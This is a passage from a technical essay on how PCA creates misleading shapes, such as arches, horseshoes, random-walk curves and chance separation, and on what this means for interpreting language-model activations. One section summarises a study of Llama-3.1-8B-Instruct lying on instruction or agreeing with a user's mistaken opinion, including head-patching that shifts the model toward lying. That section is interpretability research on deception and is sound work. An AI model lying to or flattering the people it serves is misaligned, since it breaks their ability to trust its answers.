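with an error that shrinks as the number of members grows. For the simple waves of the five-sample table, the two numbers would be π ≈ 3.14 and 2π ≈ 6.28. Because 3.67 is larger than π, PC1 reaches its maximum shortly before the end of the line and then turns back. The tips of the arch curl inwards, which is what distinguishes a horseshoe from an arch, and PC2 is no longer exactly a quadratic function of PC1.

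The curl is small here, since the outermost members are at about 97% of the maximum, but it grows when similarity fades faster. If similarity faded five times as fast, the same calculation would put the outermost member at 69% of the maximum, level with someone about two-thirds of the way along the line. So PC1 can rank samples wrongly near the ends. A researcher who used PC1 alone to measure a concept would then place the most extreme samples among the moderate ones, although their order would still be clear along the curve.

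The real votes produced two horseshoes, one for each party. PC1 separated Democrats from Republicans, and the next two components had much smaller, almost equal eigenvalues (0.0076 and 0.0063, against 0.13 for PC1). Diaconis and colleagues explained this by extending the model to two separate lines. In the extended model, PC2 orders the members of one party and PC3 orders the members of the other, so these components are not evidence of two further issues that divided the whole House. By analogy, prompts on two unrelated topics, each graded from mild to extreme, could produce one component that separates the topics and, for each topic, another that orders its prompts by grade.

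The order of points along a horseshoe also doesn't identify what the order measures. The researchers compared it with ratings by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal advocacy group that scored members on 20 votes. The two orders mostly matched, but Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, both Republicans with a score of 15%, ranked 248th and 373rd along the horseshoe. Each had taken the liberal side on three votes, but never on the same one. Position along the horseshoe reflected who voted with whom, which is related to ideology but not identical to it.

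### Artifact or information?

Ecologists have argued about the arch since at least the 1970s. Mark Hill and Hugh Gauch called it "simply a mathematical artifact, corresponding to no real structure in the data", as quoted in van der Maarel's *On the Interpretability of Ordination Diagrams* (1980). Their remedy, detrended correspondence analysis, cuts the first axis into segments and shifts the samples in each segment up or down until every segment has the same average on the second axis. It also rescales the first axis, where the ends would otherwise look compressed. The five-sample table shows this compression on PC1, where the gaps between neighbours are 0.36, 0.59, 0.59 and 0.36, although all the steps are equal.

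Detrending flattens an arch, but it also flattens anything else on the second axis that follows a curve along the first. The result also depends on the number of segments, which is an arbitrary choice. According to the online guide *Detrended correspondence analysis*, different numbers of segments give different plots, especially with few samples, and can change the order of the axes. Wartenberg, Ferson and Rohlf (1987) argued that the method was no better than the ones it was meant to replace and perhaps worse. They recommended leaving the arch in the two-dimensional plot and recognizing that it represents a single dimension. Peet, Knox and colleagues (1988) defended detrending in *Putting things in order*.

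Van der Maarel raised a different objection, that the second axis sometimes reflected a real variable. He cited a study of plants along the Great Dyke, a long ridge of mineral-rich rock in what is now Zimbabwe, where the data formed an arch. Soil moisture fell along the first part of the underlying gradient, kept falling along the second as heavy metals increased, and rose along the third. Moisture was high at both ends and low in the middle, which is the pattern of PC2. An ecologist who dismissed PC2 as an artifact could have missed a real variable. But the correlation wouldn't be enough to show that PC2 represented moisture, since any ordered set of plant communities can produce that pattern.

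Van der Maarel suggested splitting the samples into subsets and analyzing each separately. When a colleague did this with samples from a limestone slope, the subsets produced horseshoes again, though weaker ones. The wave account predicts this, because the samples within each subset are still ordered along a line. If the original arch came from a variable that falls along one half of the line and rises along the other, there would be no reason to expect a new arch within each half.

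Podani and Miklos (2002), in *Resemblance coefficients and the horseshoe effect in principal coordinates analysis*, showed that an arch can also appear when the number of species changes along the gradient, even when no species replaces another. The five-sample table is an example, with features in place of species. They noted that the Manhattan distance avoids the arch in this case. It adds up the absolute differences between two samples without squaring them, so samples k steps apart in the table are at distance k, and classical scaling puts them on a straight line.

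Podani and Miklos also found that several measures of resemblance common in ecology produce arches from perfectly linear data, so the curve comes from the measure. Something similar can happen with activations if a researcher scales each one to length one before comparing them, as cosine similarity does implicitly. The points (1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) lie on a straight line, but after rescaling they lie on an arc, at (0.71, −0.71), (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). Podani and Miklos concluded that the shape of a plot isn't enough to identify its cause, because very different data can produce similar curves and even circles.

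Morton and colleagues regard the horseshoe as useful because it shows that samples have an order and that different species occupy different parts of that order. This is compatible with much of what Hill and Gauch said, including their correct point that an arch needs no second environmental variable. But the arch does correspond to structure in the data whenever the samples follow a curved path, as in both the band table and the five-sample table.

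### Removing the effect of order

Later methods try to remove the arch without cutting the plot into segments. If researchers know the order of the samples, they can put it into the model. Canonical correspondence analysis, for example, restricts the axes to combinations of measured environmental variables. In *Putting things in even better order*, Palmer (1993) tested the method on simulated data of a kind that detrending usually handles poorly. It performed well, but it can only find gradients that someone has measured.

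In *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (2012), Frichot, Schoville and colleagues analyzed genetic data by assuming that some of the similarity between two individuals comes from living near each other, and looking for components in the rest. They simulated two lines of 50 populations with a barrier between them. PCA gave a horseshoe with a break in PC1 at the barrier, while their method gave two distinct clusters. In data from 418 people in 27 Asian populations, PCA gave a continuous horseshoe, while their method gave a Central Asian cluster and an East Asian cluster, with the Uyghur and Hazara samples in between.

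The result of the correction depends on the distance scale it uses. In a simulation of a single line of populations, a small scale removed only the third wave and a larger one removed all three. Frichot and colleagues chose the scale that best separated the groups according to a standard statistic. Because a scale chosen this way will tend to show separate groups, the clusters are less convincing as independent evidence.

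Time produces the same effect as distance. François and Jay (2020), in *Factor analysis of ancient population genomic samples*, simulated 41 samples from a single population over 4,000 generations, without migration or splits. Gene frequencies drifted at random, and PCA arranged the samples in a horseshoe from oldest to most recent. The similarity between two samples depended on how much drift they shared, as in a random walk, and the eigenvectors of a table of such similarities are again waves. Correcting for the sample dates collapsed the horseshoe into a single cluster, the correct result for one population.

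Hoops and Knights (2023), in *LMdist*, correct the distances without knowing the order of the samples in advance. Their method treats only distances below a chosen radius as reliable. It links each sample to its neighbours within that radius, adds the shortest extra links needed to connect all the samples, and replaces each longer distance with the length of the shortest route through the links. In the five-sample table, linking only neighbours changes the distance from sample 1 to sample 5 from 2 to 4, and scaling then gives a straight line.

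In the soil data, this method largely removed the arch. PC1 still followed pH, and PC2 now correlated with the amount of silt and clay (0.51) and with seasonal temperature (0.49), a second source of variation that the arch had hidden. The method mainly improved PC2, since the correlation between pH differences and distances barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.74.

Hoops and Knights suggest first checking whether the distances have a long left tail, with most pairs near the maximum distance, which is a sign of saturation. This check is useful for ecological data but can miss an arch not caused by saturation. In the five-sample table, for example, short distances are the most common and the tail is on the right.

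### What an arch means for a concept axis

Suppose a researcher runs five sentences, graded from gloomy to cheerful, through a language model, and the activations follow the five-sample table. PC1 orders the sentences by sentiment. PC2 puts the gloomiest and the most cheerful on one side and the neutral one on the other. Sentiment alone would produce this picture if the model represented different degrees of it with different features. A researcher used to seeing emotions plotted by pleasantness and arousal might still call PC2 "emotional intensity" and report that the model represents two concepts.

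Intensity could still be real, as moisture was on the Great Dyke. Testing this requires sentences for which the two explanations predict different results. For example, a review that mixes strong praise with strong criticism and a bland review could both be neutral overall. They should be far apart on PC2 if it represents intensity, but close together if it only reflects the curve of the sentiment scale. The original five sentences can't distinguish the two explanations because they contain only one level of intensity for each level of sentiment.

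If the model represented sentiment along a single straight axis, the graded sentences would lie on a straight line apart from noise, and PC2 would have no systematic relation to their order. An arch in unscaled activations, from sentences that differ only in sentiment, is therefore evidence against a straight axis. A researcher who presents the arch as proof of a "sentiment axis" has misread it, even if PC1 orders the sentences perfectly.

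A single direction can still track sentiment. In the five-sample table, the direction from sample 1 to sample 5 is (½, ½, ½, ½) after scaling to length one. The projections of the five samples onto it are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. These are evenly spaced, so this direction tracks sentiment more accurately than PC1, which compresses the spacing at the ends. A linear probe could therefore recover the degree of sentiment exactly, even though the representation bends at every step.

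Using that direction to change the model is riskier. Moving sample 1 halfway towards sample 5 gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has the same projection as the neutral sample, (1, 1, 0, 0). But these two points are 1 apart, as far as neighbouring samples are from each other. The shifted activation would be neutral on the axis but wouldn't resemble the activation of any neutral sentence, and the model might process it quite differently from one.

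## Curves across layers, positions and numbers in language models

A researcher chose the order of the five sentences in the last example, but many samples from language models already have an order. Researchers follow one token through the layers, compare successive tokens in a text, save copies of a model at intervals during training (checkpoints), or run prompts that differ only in a number or a date. Layers and checkpoints form running totals, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream and each training step adds a small change to the model's parameters. The natural null model for a running total is a random walk, in which every step goes in a random direction. Prompts about 1910 and 1911 don't add to each other, so their null model should be one in which similarity simply decreases as the gap between the numbers grows.

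### Why a random walk looks purposeful

In two dimensions, a random walk is a scribble. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that in very many dimensions its PCA plot is a smooth, simple curve. The walk is

x(t) = x(t−1) + ξ(t)

where ξ(t) is a random vector with an average of zero. In outline, the proof goes like this:

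1. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. In 5,120 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.014. A random walk is therefore nearly the same as the five-sample table, in which each step switched on a new feature.
2. If the steps have length 1, the similarity between positions s and t is the number of steps they have in common, which is the smaller of s and t.
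3. The inverse of this table of similarities has 2 on the diagonal, −1 on either side of it and 0 elsewhere, except in one corner. Its eigenvectors are approximately waves, for the same reason as with other ordered samples. The eigenvalue of wave k is 2[1 − cos(πk/n)], which is about π²k²/n² for slow waves.
4. Inverting a table inverts its eigenvalues, so the variance along component k is about n²/(π²k²). On the same scale, the total variance after centring is about n²/6.

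Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the explained variance of component k:

6/(π²k²)

| Component | Explained variance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 2 | 15% | 76% |
| 3 | 7% | 83% |
| 4 | 4% | 87% |
| 5 | 2% | 89% |
| 6 | 2% | 91% |

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein round the variance explained by two components up from 76% to roughly 80%. Even 76% would normally persuade a reader that a plot showed most of the structure in the data.

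The coordinate on component k at step t is proportional to (1/k)·cos(πkt/n). Plotting two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that swings at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. PC2 against PC1 gives an arch, and PC3 against PC1 gives a curve with two bends. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the predicted and actual coordinates mostly differed by less than the width of the plotted line.

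The proof assumes that the steps are independent and that there are many more dimensions than steps. The steps can favour some directions over others, as long as they can go in many more directions than there are steps. A model with 32 layers gives only 33 points in a space of thousands of dimensions, so it meets the second assumption unless its layers write mostly to a few directions. Independence is less realistic, because each layer's output depends on what the earlier layers wrote. With fewer dimensions, the curves become noisier but PC1's share of the variance tends to grow, so that share is at least as misleading.

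### Drift, momentum and mean reversion

Drift adds the same displacement to every step. Over a long walk, PC1 lines up with the drift, and the other components behave like those of a walk without drift. With 33 points, a drift only a quarter as long as the random part of each step contributes about as much variance as the random parts do, and it raises PC1's share of the variance from 61% to about 80%.

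When a walk has momentum, each step partly repeats the one before. The components are still waves, but in a walk of limited length the first few account for more of the variance than they would without momentum.

At each step, mean reversion pulls the walk towards a centre by a fraction α of its distance from that centre. For roughly the first 1/(2α) steps, the path looks like an ordinary random walk. After that it wanders at a nearly constant distance from the centre, and the variance spreads more evenly over the components. In simulations of 1,000 steps, α = 0.0001 made almost no difference, while α = 0.1 made the curves unrecognizable.

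Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these walks with the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters. Its path resembled a random walk with strong drift, even though the network had learned to classify 71% of its validation images correctly. A process that isn't random can therefore still match the null model, but a plot that matches is not evidence of anything more than a random walk.

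### Oscillations from smoothness and small shifts

PCA also produces waves from data that aren't running totals. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that these waves appear when data vary smoothly over time or space, and when a brief signal occurs at slightly different times in different recordings, even if the data contain no oscillation.

An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the effect of small shifts. Suppose that many neurons respond to an event with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but at different strengths. All the responses then lie along one direction, and PCA finds one component. If neuron i responds slightly early, by an amount τᵢ, its response is

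aᵢ·z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ·z(t) + aᵢτᵢ·z′(t)

where aᵢ is the strength and z′ is the slope of the signal. The second term adds a second component, which goes up and then down as the bell rises and falls. It looks like an oscillation, but it comes from the timing differences. In the study's own data, the second and third components of one set closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. Something similar could happen in a language model if several features respond to the same event in a text, such as the end of a quotation, and some respond a token or two later than others.

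*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's paper, illustrates the problem with three datasets that have the same principal components: a single bell-shaped cloud, a mixture of clouds, and a dinosaur drawn with one continuous line. The components therefore can't identify what produced the data. Dyer and Kording see some promise in more flexible methods but point out that these can also show structure that isn't in the data. For example, one method designed to look for rotations in brain activity has found them in data that contain none.

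### Paths through the layers

Plots of activations by layer usually show a smooth path. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the last token's activations form smooth curves ordered by depth in three instruction-tuned models, and presents this "layer-aligned geometric trajectory" as a new discovery. But the residual stream is a running total of the layers' outputs, so PCA would put the layers in order even if every layer added a random vector. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) describes curving paths in a plot from an autoencoder, a network that compresses each activation into two numbers and then reconstructs it. Neighbouring layers still resemble each other when an autoencoder replaces PCA, so these paths also need to be compared with a random walk.

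A random walk with 33 points gives a PC1 that rises along the walk and a PC2 that peaks in the middle and then falls. The same patterns in such a plot therefore don't show, on their own, that PC1 is something the model builds up with depth or that PC2 is something separate that peaks in the middle layers and then fades.

Some recent studies compare trajectories with random ones. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of token compression, counts how many components it takes to explain 99% of a trajectory's variance. It then builds a random walk by shuffling the lengths of the trajectory's steps and giving each step a random direction. In a model with 135 million parameters, the real trajectories needed 13.1 components on average and the random ones 14.7. In a model with 360 million, the figures were 15.3 and 18.3. So most of the apparent simplicity in these two models would also appear in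 a random walk. In Llama-3.1-8B, the real trajectories needed 82.8 components and the random ones only 51.3. Without this comparison, a reader might have called Llama's trajectories low-dimensional too, since 83 is a small fraction of the thousands of dimensions available.

*The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) uses a similar null model, with 1,000 random paths that have the same step lengths as the real one. It works in the full space, so it discards no dimensions. The paper divides the path's length by the distance between its ends, and counts the joints where the angle between successive steps is below 80 or above 100 degrees. It takes an excess of either measure over the null model as a sign of curvature.

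The second statistic doesn't distinguish bending from straightening. In thousands of dimensions, almost all the angles in a random path are within a few degrees of 90, so nearly any dependence between successive steps produces an excess. If each step included a steady drift half as long as its random part, the typical angle would be about 78 degrees. Most joints would then count towards curvature, even though the path would be straighter than a random one.

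A null model can also include drift. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) follows tokens through the layers of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and tests how well a held-out token's next step can be predicted from its current position in activation space. One null model uses the same distribution of steps at every depth. A stronger one gives each pair of neighbouring layers its own average step. A model can beat the stronger null only if the next step depends on the token's position in that space, not just on its layer.

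The study also shows that one set of components can represent some layers much better than others. Its 16 components account for 82.7% of the variance when all the layers are pooled, but only 12% of the variance within the starting layer, 79% in the middle of the network and 52% at the output. A path plotted with these components might therefore begin with tokens that look tightly clustered but are actually widely scattered.

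### Truth directions that turn around

PCA is less likely to mislead when researchers use it only for display. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements with an instruction either to be honest or to lie. For each instruction, they computed the difference-of-means direction between true and false statements at every layer. The two directions were roughly parallel when they first emerged, perpendicular in the middle layers and nearly opposite by the later ones. The figures show this in two principal components, but the researchers computed all the angles in the full residual stream.

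The cosine of the angle between the two directions fell towards −1. A random walk doesn't explain this result, because independent random steps would have brought the cosine towards 0. The same reversal appeared when the model had instructions to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and when it had to describe left and right from another person's viewpoint.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms its representation to suit the instruction. But two axes that never move could produce the same angles. Suppose that truth lies along one direction and the answer that the model is about to give lies along a perpendicular one. Suppose also that truth dominates in early layers and the answer in later ones. An honest answer agrees with the truth and a lie reverses it, so the differences of means for the two instructions would be

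(cos θ, sin θ) and (cos θ, −sin θ)

with θ growing from 0 to 90 degrees through the layers. The cosine of the angle between them is cos 2θ, which falls from 1 to −1. One way to separate the two accounts would be to ask for the answer as a letter, A or B, and change at random which letter stands for "true". The next word would then no longer depend on the truth of the statement in a fixed way.

The researchers also copied the average outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of an attention module, from lying runs into honest ones. Copying from a few heads in the middle layers shifted the model's answers towards lying and rotated the truth direction, while copying from randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the lying and the rotation have a common cause, but they don't claim that one causes the other.

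They projected each individual prompt's path through the layers onto three directions they had defined with labels. A classifier using these projections distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Its accuracy was still 77% on instructions with wordings that were not in its training data. A generic walk would not give this result, because it would not depend on which prompts led to lies.

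### Token positions and training checkpoints

Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, averaged activations over many texts to see the effect of a token's position. In GPT-2, which adds a learned vector for each position to the token's starting activation, the positions formed a helix-like curve, with clear patterns in every pair of the first six components. If neighbouring positions have similar vectors, that smoothness alone is enough to produce waves in several components, although a random walk isn't the right comparison because the vectors aren't running totals.

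LLaMA has no such vectors. It encodes position by rotating quantities inside its attention modules, and its positions formed a long tail that led into a dense cloud. Ning and colleagues say they can't tell from their plots whether this comes from the rotations or from attention outputs converging as the number of earlier tokens grows. The second possibility is a walk with shrinking steps, because one more token barely changes an average over 1,000 tokens but can change an average over three a lot. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found similar long tails in training runs where early steps were larger than later ones.

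*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applies PCA to the outputs of transformers at successive training checkpoints. In an appendix, the researchers warn that turning points in the plot can come from the Lissajous effect. They treat one trend in the curves as meaningful only because the models' errors on unfamiliar kinds of data follow a matching trend.

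The position of a turning point can still be informative, because it depends on when the model changed fastest. In a random walk with equal steps, PC2 reverses direction exactly halfway through. If the steps in the second half are three times as long as those in the first, it reverses two-thirds of the way through. If a model develops in stages, the turn may fall near a transition between them. Every such path has a turn somewhere, so its existence means nothing, but a turn far from the middle is a reason to examine the model's behaviour at that point in training.

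### Months and years

Language models often arrange the months in a circle and the years of history along an open curve. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive both shapes from the text that models learn from. They start with word embedding models, simple systems that give each word one vector based on which words appear near each other. For words i and j, the relevant quantity is approximately

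log(Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ·Pⱼ))

where Pᵢⱼ is how often the two words appear together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are how often each appears at all. Earlier work had shown that the principal components of the learned vectors match the leading eigenvectors of the table of these values.

If the value for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the leading components are a pair of waves that together give a circle, as with any samples spaced evenly around a loop. Years don't wrap around, so they give an open curve, with tips that curl inward like those of the horseshoe of House members. In Wikipedia text, the values fell roughly exponentially with the gap in time, and the predicted curves closely matched those in word embeddings and in a large language model. The 48 contiguous US states gave similar slow waves across the map.

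The circle also survives without direct information about which months appear together. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the month–month entries from the table for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, and with vectors of 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out May, which has other meanings.) Words such as "ski" and "beach" are more common at certain times of year, and the months' associations with them were enough to recover the order of the months. Replacing these seasonal words with the numbers from "one" to "seventeen" didn't work.

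The order of the months is learned structure, not an artifact of PCA. PCA isn't given the calendar order, and there are almost 20 million ways to arrange 12 points around a circle, even counting mirror images as the same, so the right order is very unlikely to appear by chance. In plots of layers, by contrast, addition alone puts the points in order.

The individual components are less informative. As in the maps of human genes, the similarities are real, but similarity that fades with distance is enough to produce a series of waves. Three ripples in a plot of years therefore don't have to reflect three turning points in history.

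The theory also helps explain why a linear probe can predict a year from activations even when the years lie on a curve. A combination of waves can approximate a straight line, and Karkada and colleagues prove that the approximation improves as the probe uses more components. A successful probe for dates is therefore weak evidence for a straight time axis. The proofs cover only word embeddings, and the match with large language models is an empirical observation. In those models, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, which a theory with one fixed vector per word can't explain.

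### Evidence that a model uses the curve

A model can learn a structure that it doesn't use to produce its output. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) cite Hanna and colleagues, who found that the numbers from 0 to 100 formed a U shape in a model's activations. The U shape had no causal role in the model's output, and the evidence for it came from only one type of prompt.

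Engels and colleagues searched for circles with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar entries and examined the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months formed circles in some of these reconstructions. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first measured how strongly the group was active.

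They also defined a two-dimensional feature as irreducible if it isn't just two simpler features plotted together. One test rotates the axes and finds the angle at which the two coordinates share the least information. If they share almost none, the feature splits into two independent parts. For days of the week, the minimum shared information was 0.95 bits, so the coordinates were never close to independent. But an arch that comes from ordering alone would also pass this test, because its PC2 is a function of its PC1.

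Stronger evidence comes from interventions that tested whether the models use the circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B can do arithmetic that wraps around, such as working out which day of the week comes a given number of days after another. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circular representations in these models, and the results supported the conclusion that the circles are a basic unit of the computation.

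*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines a curve in much more detail. It studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width, which requires the model to track how many characters it has used since the last line break. A linear probe predicted this count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. But when the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance.

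That 95% is weak evidence, since six components of a random walk would explain 91% of the variance. The similarities between counts are better evidence. In a centred random walk, similarity falls with distance, and once it becomes negative it stays negative. In Haiku, similarity was positive for nearby counts, negative for more distant ones, and positive again for those still further apart.

Gurnee and colleagues explain this rebound with a model of 150 points on a circle. In 150 dimensions, each point can resemble its neighbours and be perpendicular to all the others. Projecting the points into five dimensions while preserving as much of this pattern as possible produces the same rebounds and makes the curve ripple. The ripples are in a sense a projection artifact, but the language model itself packs the counts into a few dimensions, so the ripples are part of its representation and would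 exist without any plot.

The researchers tested in two ways whether the model uses this curve. First, they deleted the leading components of the averages at an early layer, which made Haiku much worse at predicting line breaks and hardly affected its other predictions. Second, they took a prompt that was 42 characters into a line and replaced the average activation for that count with the average for a different count. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

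They also found that certain attention heads use the curvature. These heads rotate the curve of character counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which lets the model detect that the end of the line is near. This wouldn't work with a single straight axis, because a linear operation can only stretch or flip it. This is much stronger evidence than a curve in a plot, although it comes from one task in one model.

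In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as the energy that holds a nucleus together, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The vectors the networks learned for these numbers formed a helix in the first three components. Kitouni and colleagues ask whether this helix could be one of Shinn's false oscillations.

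The first argument is that a few components recover most of the network's accuracy. This is weak evidence, because nuclear properties mostly change gradually from one number to the next. Slow waves would preserve most of that information even if they came only from smoothness.

Their second argument, that the leading components also separated even numbers from odd ones, is better. Smoothness produces slow waves first, so it can't explain why a pattern that flips at every number, the fastest wave possible, appeared among the leading components. The even-odd split also makes physical sense, since nuclear theory includes a term for the pairing of protons and neutrons.

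Kitouni and colleagues then fitted a helix to the vectors and changed its shape. Stretching it shifted all the energy predictions by a constant amount, and widening it sharpened the downward arcs in the predictions. They linked these effects to two terms in a standard formula for nuclear energy, one for the volume of the nucleus and one for the imbalance between protons and neutrons.

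## Separation that appears by chance in high dimensions

Samples with no order or grouping can still look structured if there are far fewer samples than dimensions. This is usually the case with language models, because an activation has thousands of coordinates and a study may use only a few hundred prompts.

### Random labels, perfect separation

Take 200 points with 4,096 coordinates each, and draw every coordinate independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then pick 100 points at random, label them "true", and label the rest "false". The labels mean nothing, but the two class averages still differ slightly in every coordinate. An average of 100 draws has a variance of 1/100, so the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2/100. Over all the coordinates, this puts the class averages a distance apart of about

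√(4096 × 2/100) ≈ 9.05

Within each class, the points vary along the difference-of-means direction with a standard deviation of about 1, as they do along any other direction. Projecting the 200 points onto it therefore gives two clusters nine standard deviations apart. The chance that any point falls on the wrong side of the midpoint is less than one in a thousand. New points with random labels would form a single cluster, and the direction would classify them with 50% accuracy.

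The separation appears because every point helped to set the direction. A point's dot product with itself is about 4,096, and a hundredth of that, about 41, goes into its dot product with its own class average. Its dot products with the other 199 points are randomly positive or negative, and together they add noise of only about 9, which is too small to cancel the 41 that comes from the point itself.

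With n points in d dimensions, split evenly between the classes, chance alone produces a gap of √(4d/n) standard deviations. A real difference adds little to this gap. Suppose the true class averages are 4 standard deviations apart, so that a classifier using the right direction would be 98% accurate. The gap in the plot grows only from 9.05 to √(4² + 81.9) ≈ 9.9. The estimated direction has a cosine of about 4/9.9 with the true one, so on new points the gap shrinks to 4 × 4/9.9 ≈ 1.6, and accuracy falls to 79%. Pure noise and a strong distinction would therefore produce almost the same plot, and telling them apart would require held-out data.

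### Cover's count

A linear probe can separate random labels even more easily, since it can choose any direction. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted how many labellings of N points in d dimensions a flat boundary can separate:

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula requires points in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on a line. For four points in a plane, it gives 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings in which opposite corners have the same label and adjacent corners have different ones.

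The formula gives all 2ᴺ labellings when N is at most d + 1, and half of them when N is 2(d + 1). In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can therefore separate 4,097 points under any labelling, and 8,194 points under half of all labellings. If a probe perfectly classifies the 200 prompts it was trained on, that is not evidence that the activations represent the concept, because the probe could have fit random labels equally well.

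Real activations don't vary equally in all directions, and this affects the two methods differently. For the difference of means, we can replace d with an effective number of dimensions,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where the λs are the variances along the principal components of the noise. If ten of the 4,096 directions had a variance of 100 and the others a variance of 1, the effective number would be about 250. Random labels would then give a gap of about 2.2 standard deviations instead of 9. Cover's count doesn't change at all, because it depends on the number of dimensions and not on how widely the points vary along them. A probe with no penalty on large weights can use the narrow directions as easily as the wide ones.

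### A first component made of noise

PCA doesn't use labels, so random labels won't separate cleanly along PC1. But PCA always returns a PC1, even for pure noise. The spiked covariance model describes when PC1 has anything to do with a real signal. It assumes that the noise has variance 1 in every direction, and that one direction v has an additional signal variance β:

C = I + βvvᵀ

where I is the covariance matrix of the noise. Write r for the ratio d/n. When both d and n are large, PC1 carries no information about v unless β exceeds √r. Above that threshold, the angle between PC1 and v satisfies

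cos² = (1 − r/β²) / (1 + r/β)

With 200 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, r is about 20.5, so the signal variance must exceed about 4.5 times the noise variance for PC1 to reflect the signal. Even at 9 times, PC1 is about 61 degrees away from the true direction (a cosine of about 0.48). The sample's variance along PC1 would be about 33 times the noise variance, but pure noise would give about 31 times. New prompts projected onto the same PC1 would have a variance of about 3 times the noise variance.

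The prompts' positions on PC1 can match the signal better than PC1 matches the true direction. In this example, those positions have a correlation of about 0.82 with the signal, compared with 0.95 for positions along the true direction. A plot could therefore put the prompts in roughly the right order even though most of PC1 is noise. PC1 would be less suitable for changing the model's behaviour, because adding it to an activation would mostly change the activation in irrelevant directions.

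The two classes whose averages were 4 standard deviations apart contribute a signal variance of 4²/4 = 4, which is below the threshold. PCA would miss this separation, although the difference of means classified new points with 79% accuracy. So the absence of a concept from a PCA plot is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. With 2,000 prompts, the threshold would fall to about 1.4, and PC1 would have a cosine of about 0.76 with the true direction.

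These figures assume uniform noise. If ten directions had a variance of 100, as in the earlier example, a concept with a signal variance of 9 would not appear among the first ten components. PC1 would reflect real variation in something other than the concept. Correlated prompts can also make the figures too low. Two hundred statements written from ten templates may contain much less independent information than 200 unrelated ones, which makes the effective n smaller and the threshold higher.

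### How many markers it takes

The same threshold applies in genetics. McVean calculated that PCA would need more than 100 genetic markers to detect the split between his simulated samples of 80 and 20 genomes. It failed with 10 or 100 markers and separated the populations with 1,000 or more. The plot for 10 markers showed distinct groups, but they were unrelated to the populations and came from chance similarities in so few markers.

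Adding markers made the split easier to detect in McVean's analysis, while adding dimensions made the concept harder to detect in the example with prompts. Each marker carries a little information about the split, so the signal variance grows in proportion to the number of markers, while the threshold grows only with the square root of that number. If a concept is confined to one direction with fixed variance, adding other dimensions doesn't strengthen its signal. It's not obvious which case is closer to a given concept in a language model.

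Patterson, Price and Reich (2006), in *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis*, turned the theory into a significance test. They compute the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between individuals, divide the largest by the average, and compare the result with the Tracy–Widom distribution, which describes the largest eigenvalue of pure noise. If that eigenvalue is significant, they set it aside and test the next, stopping at the first that isn't. Because people tend to inherit neighbouring genetic markers together, the test replaces the number of markers with an effective number estimated from the eigenvalues.

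For two populations sampled equally, they found that the split becomes detectable when Fst exceeds

1 / √(individuals × markers)

In simulations with about a million data points, the threshold was an Fst of about 0.001. Just below it, PCA detected no significant structure, and just above it the evidence was overwhelming. STRUCTURE, a clustering program based on an explicit genetic model, began to work at about the same Fst as PCA when tested on two populations of 50 people with 1,600 markers. This suggests that below the threshold a researcher needs more data, and that a cleverer method without labels won't help much.

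The test is of limited use outside genetics. Its null model assumes that the true variance is the same in every direction, which is reasonable for people from one well-mixed population. Patterson and colleagues note that in many other fields such a test "makes little sense", and this applies clearly to activations. With 200 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, PC1 explains only about 0.75% of the variance under the null model, so almost any real set of activations would pass easily. Passing would show only that some directions vary more than others, which we already know.

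Some significant components in genetic data had causes other than ancestry. In one African dataset, the fourth component had members of the San people at both ends because the sample included relatives. In a medical study, a component correlated with the plates on which the laboratory processed the samples. Near-duplicate prompts, or prompts written in two batches, could plausibly produce similar components in activations.

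### Three hundred and twenty chances

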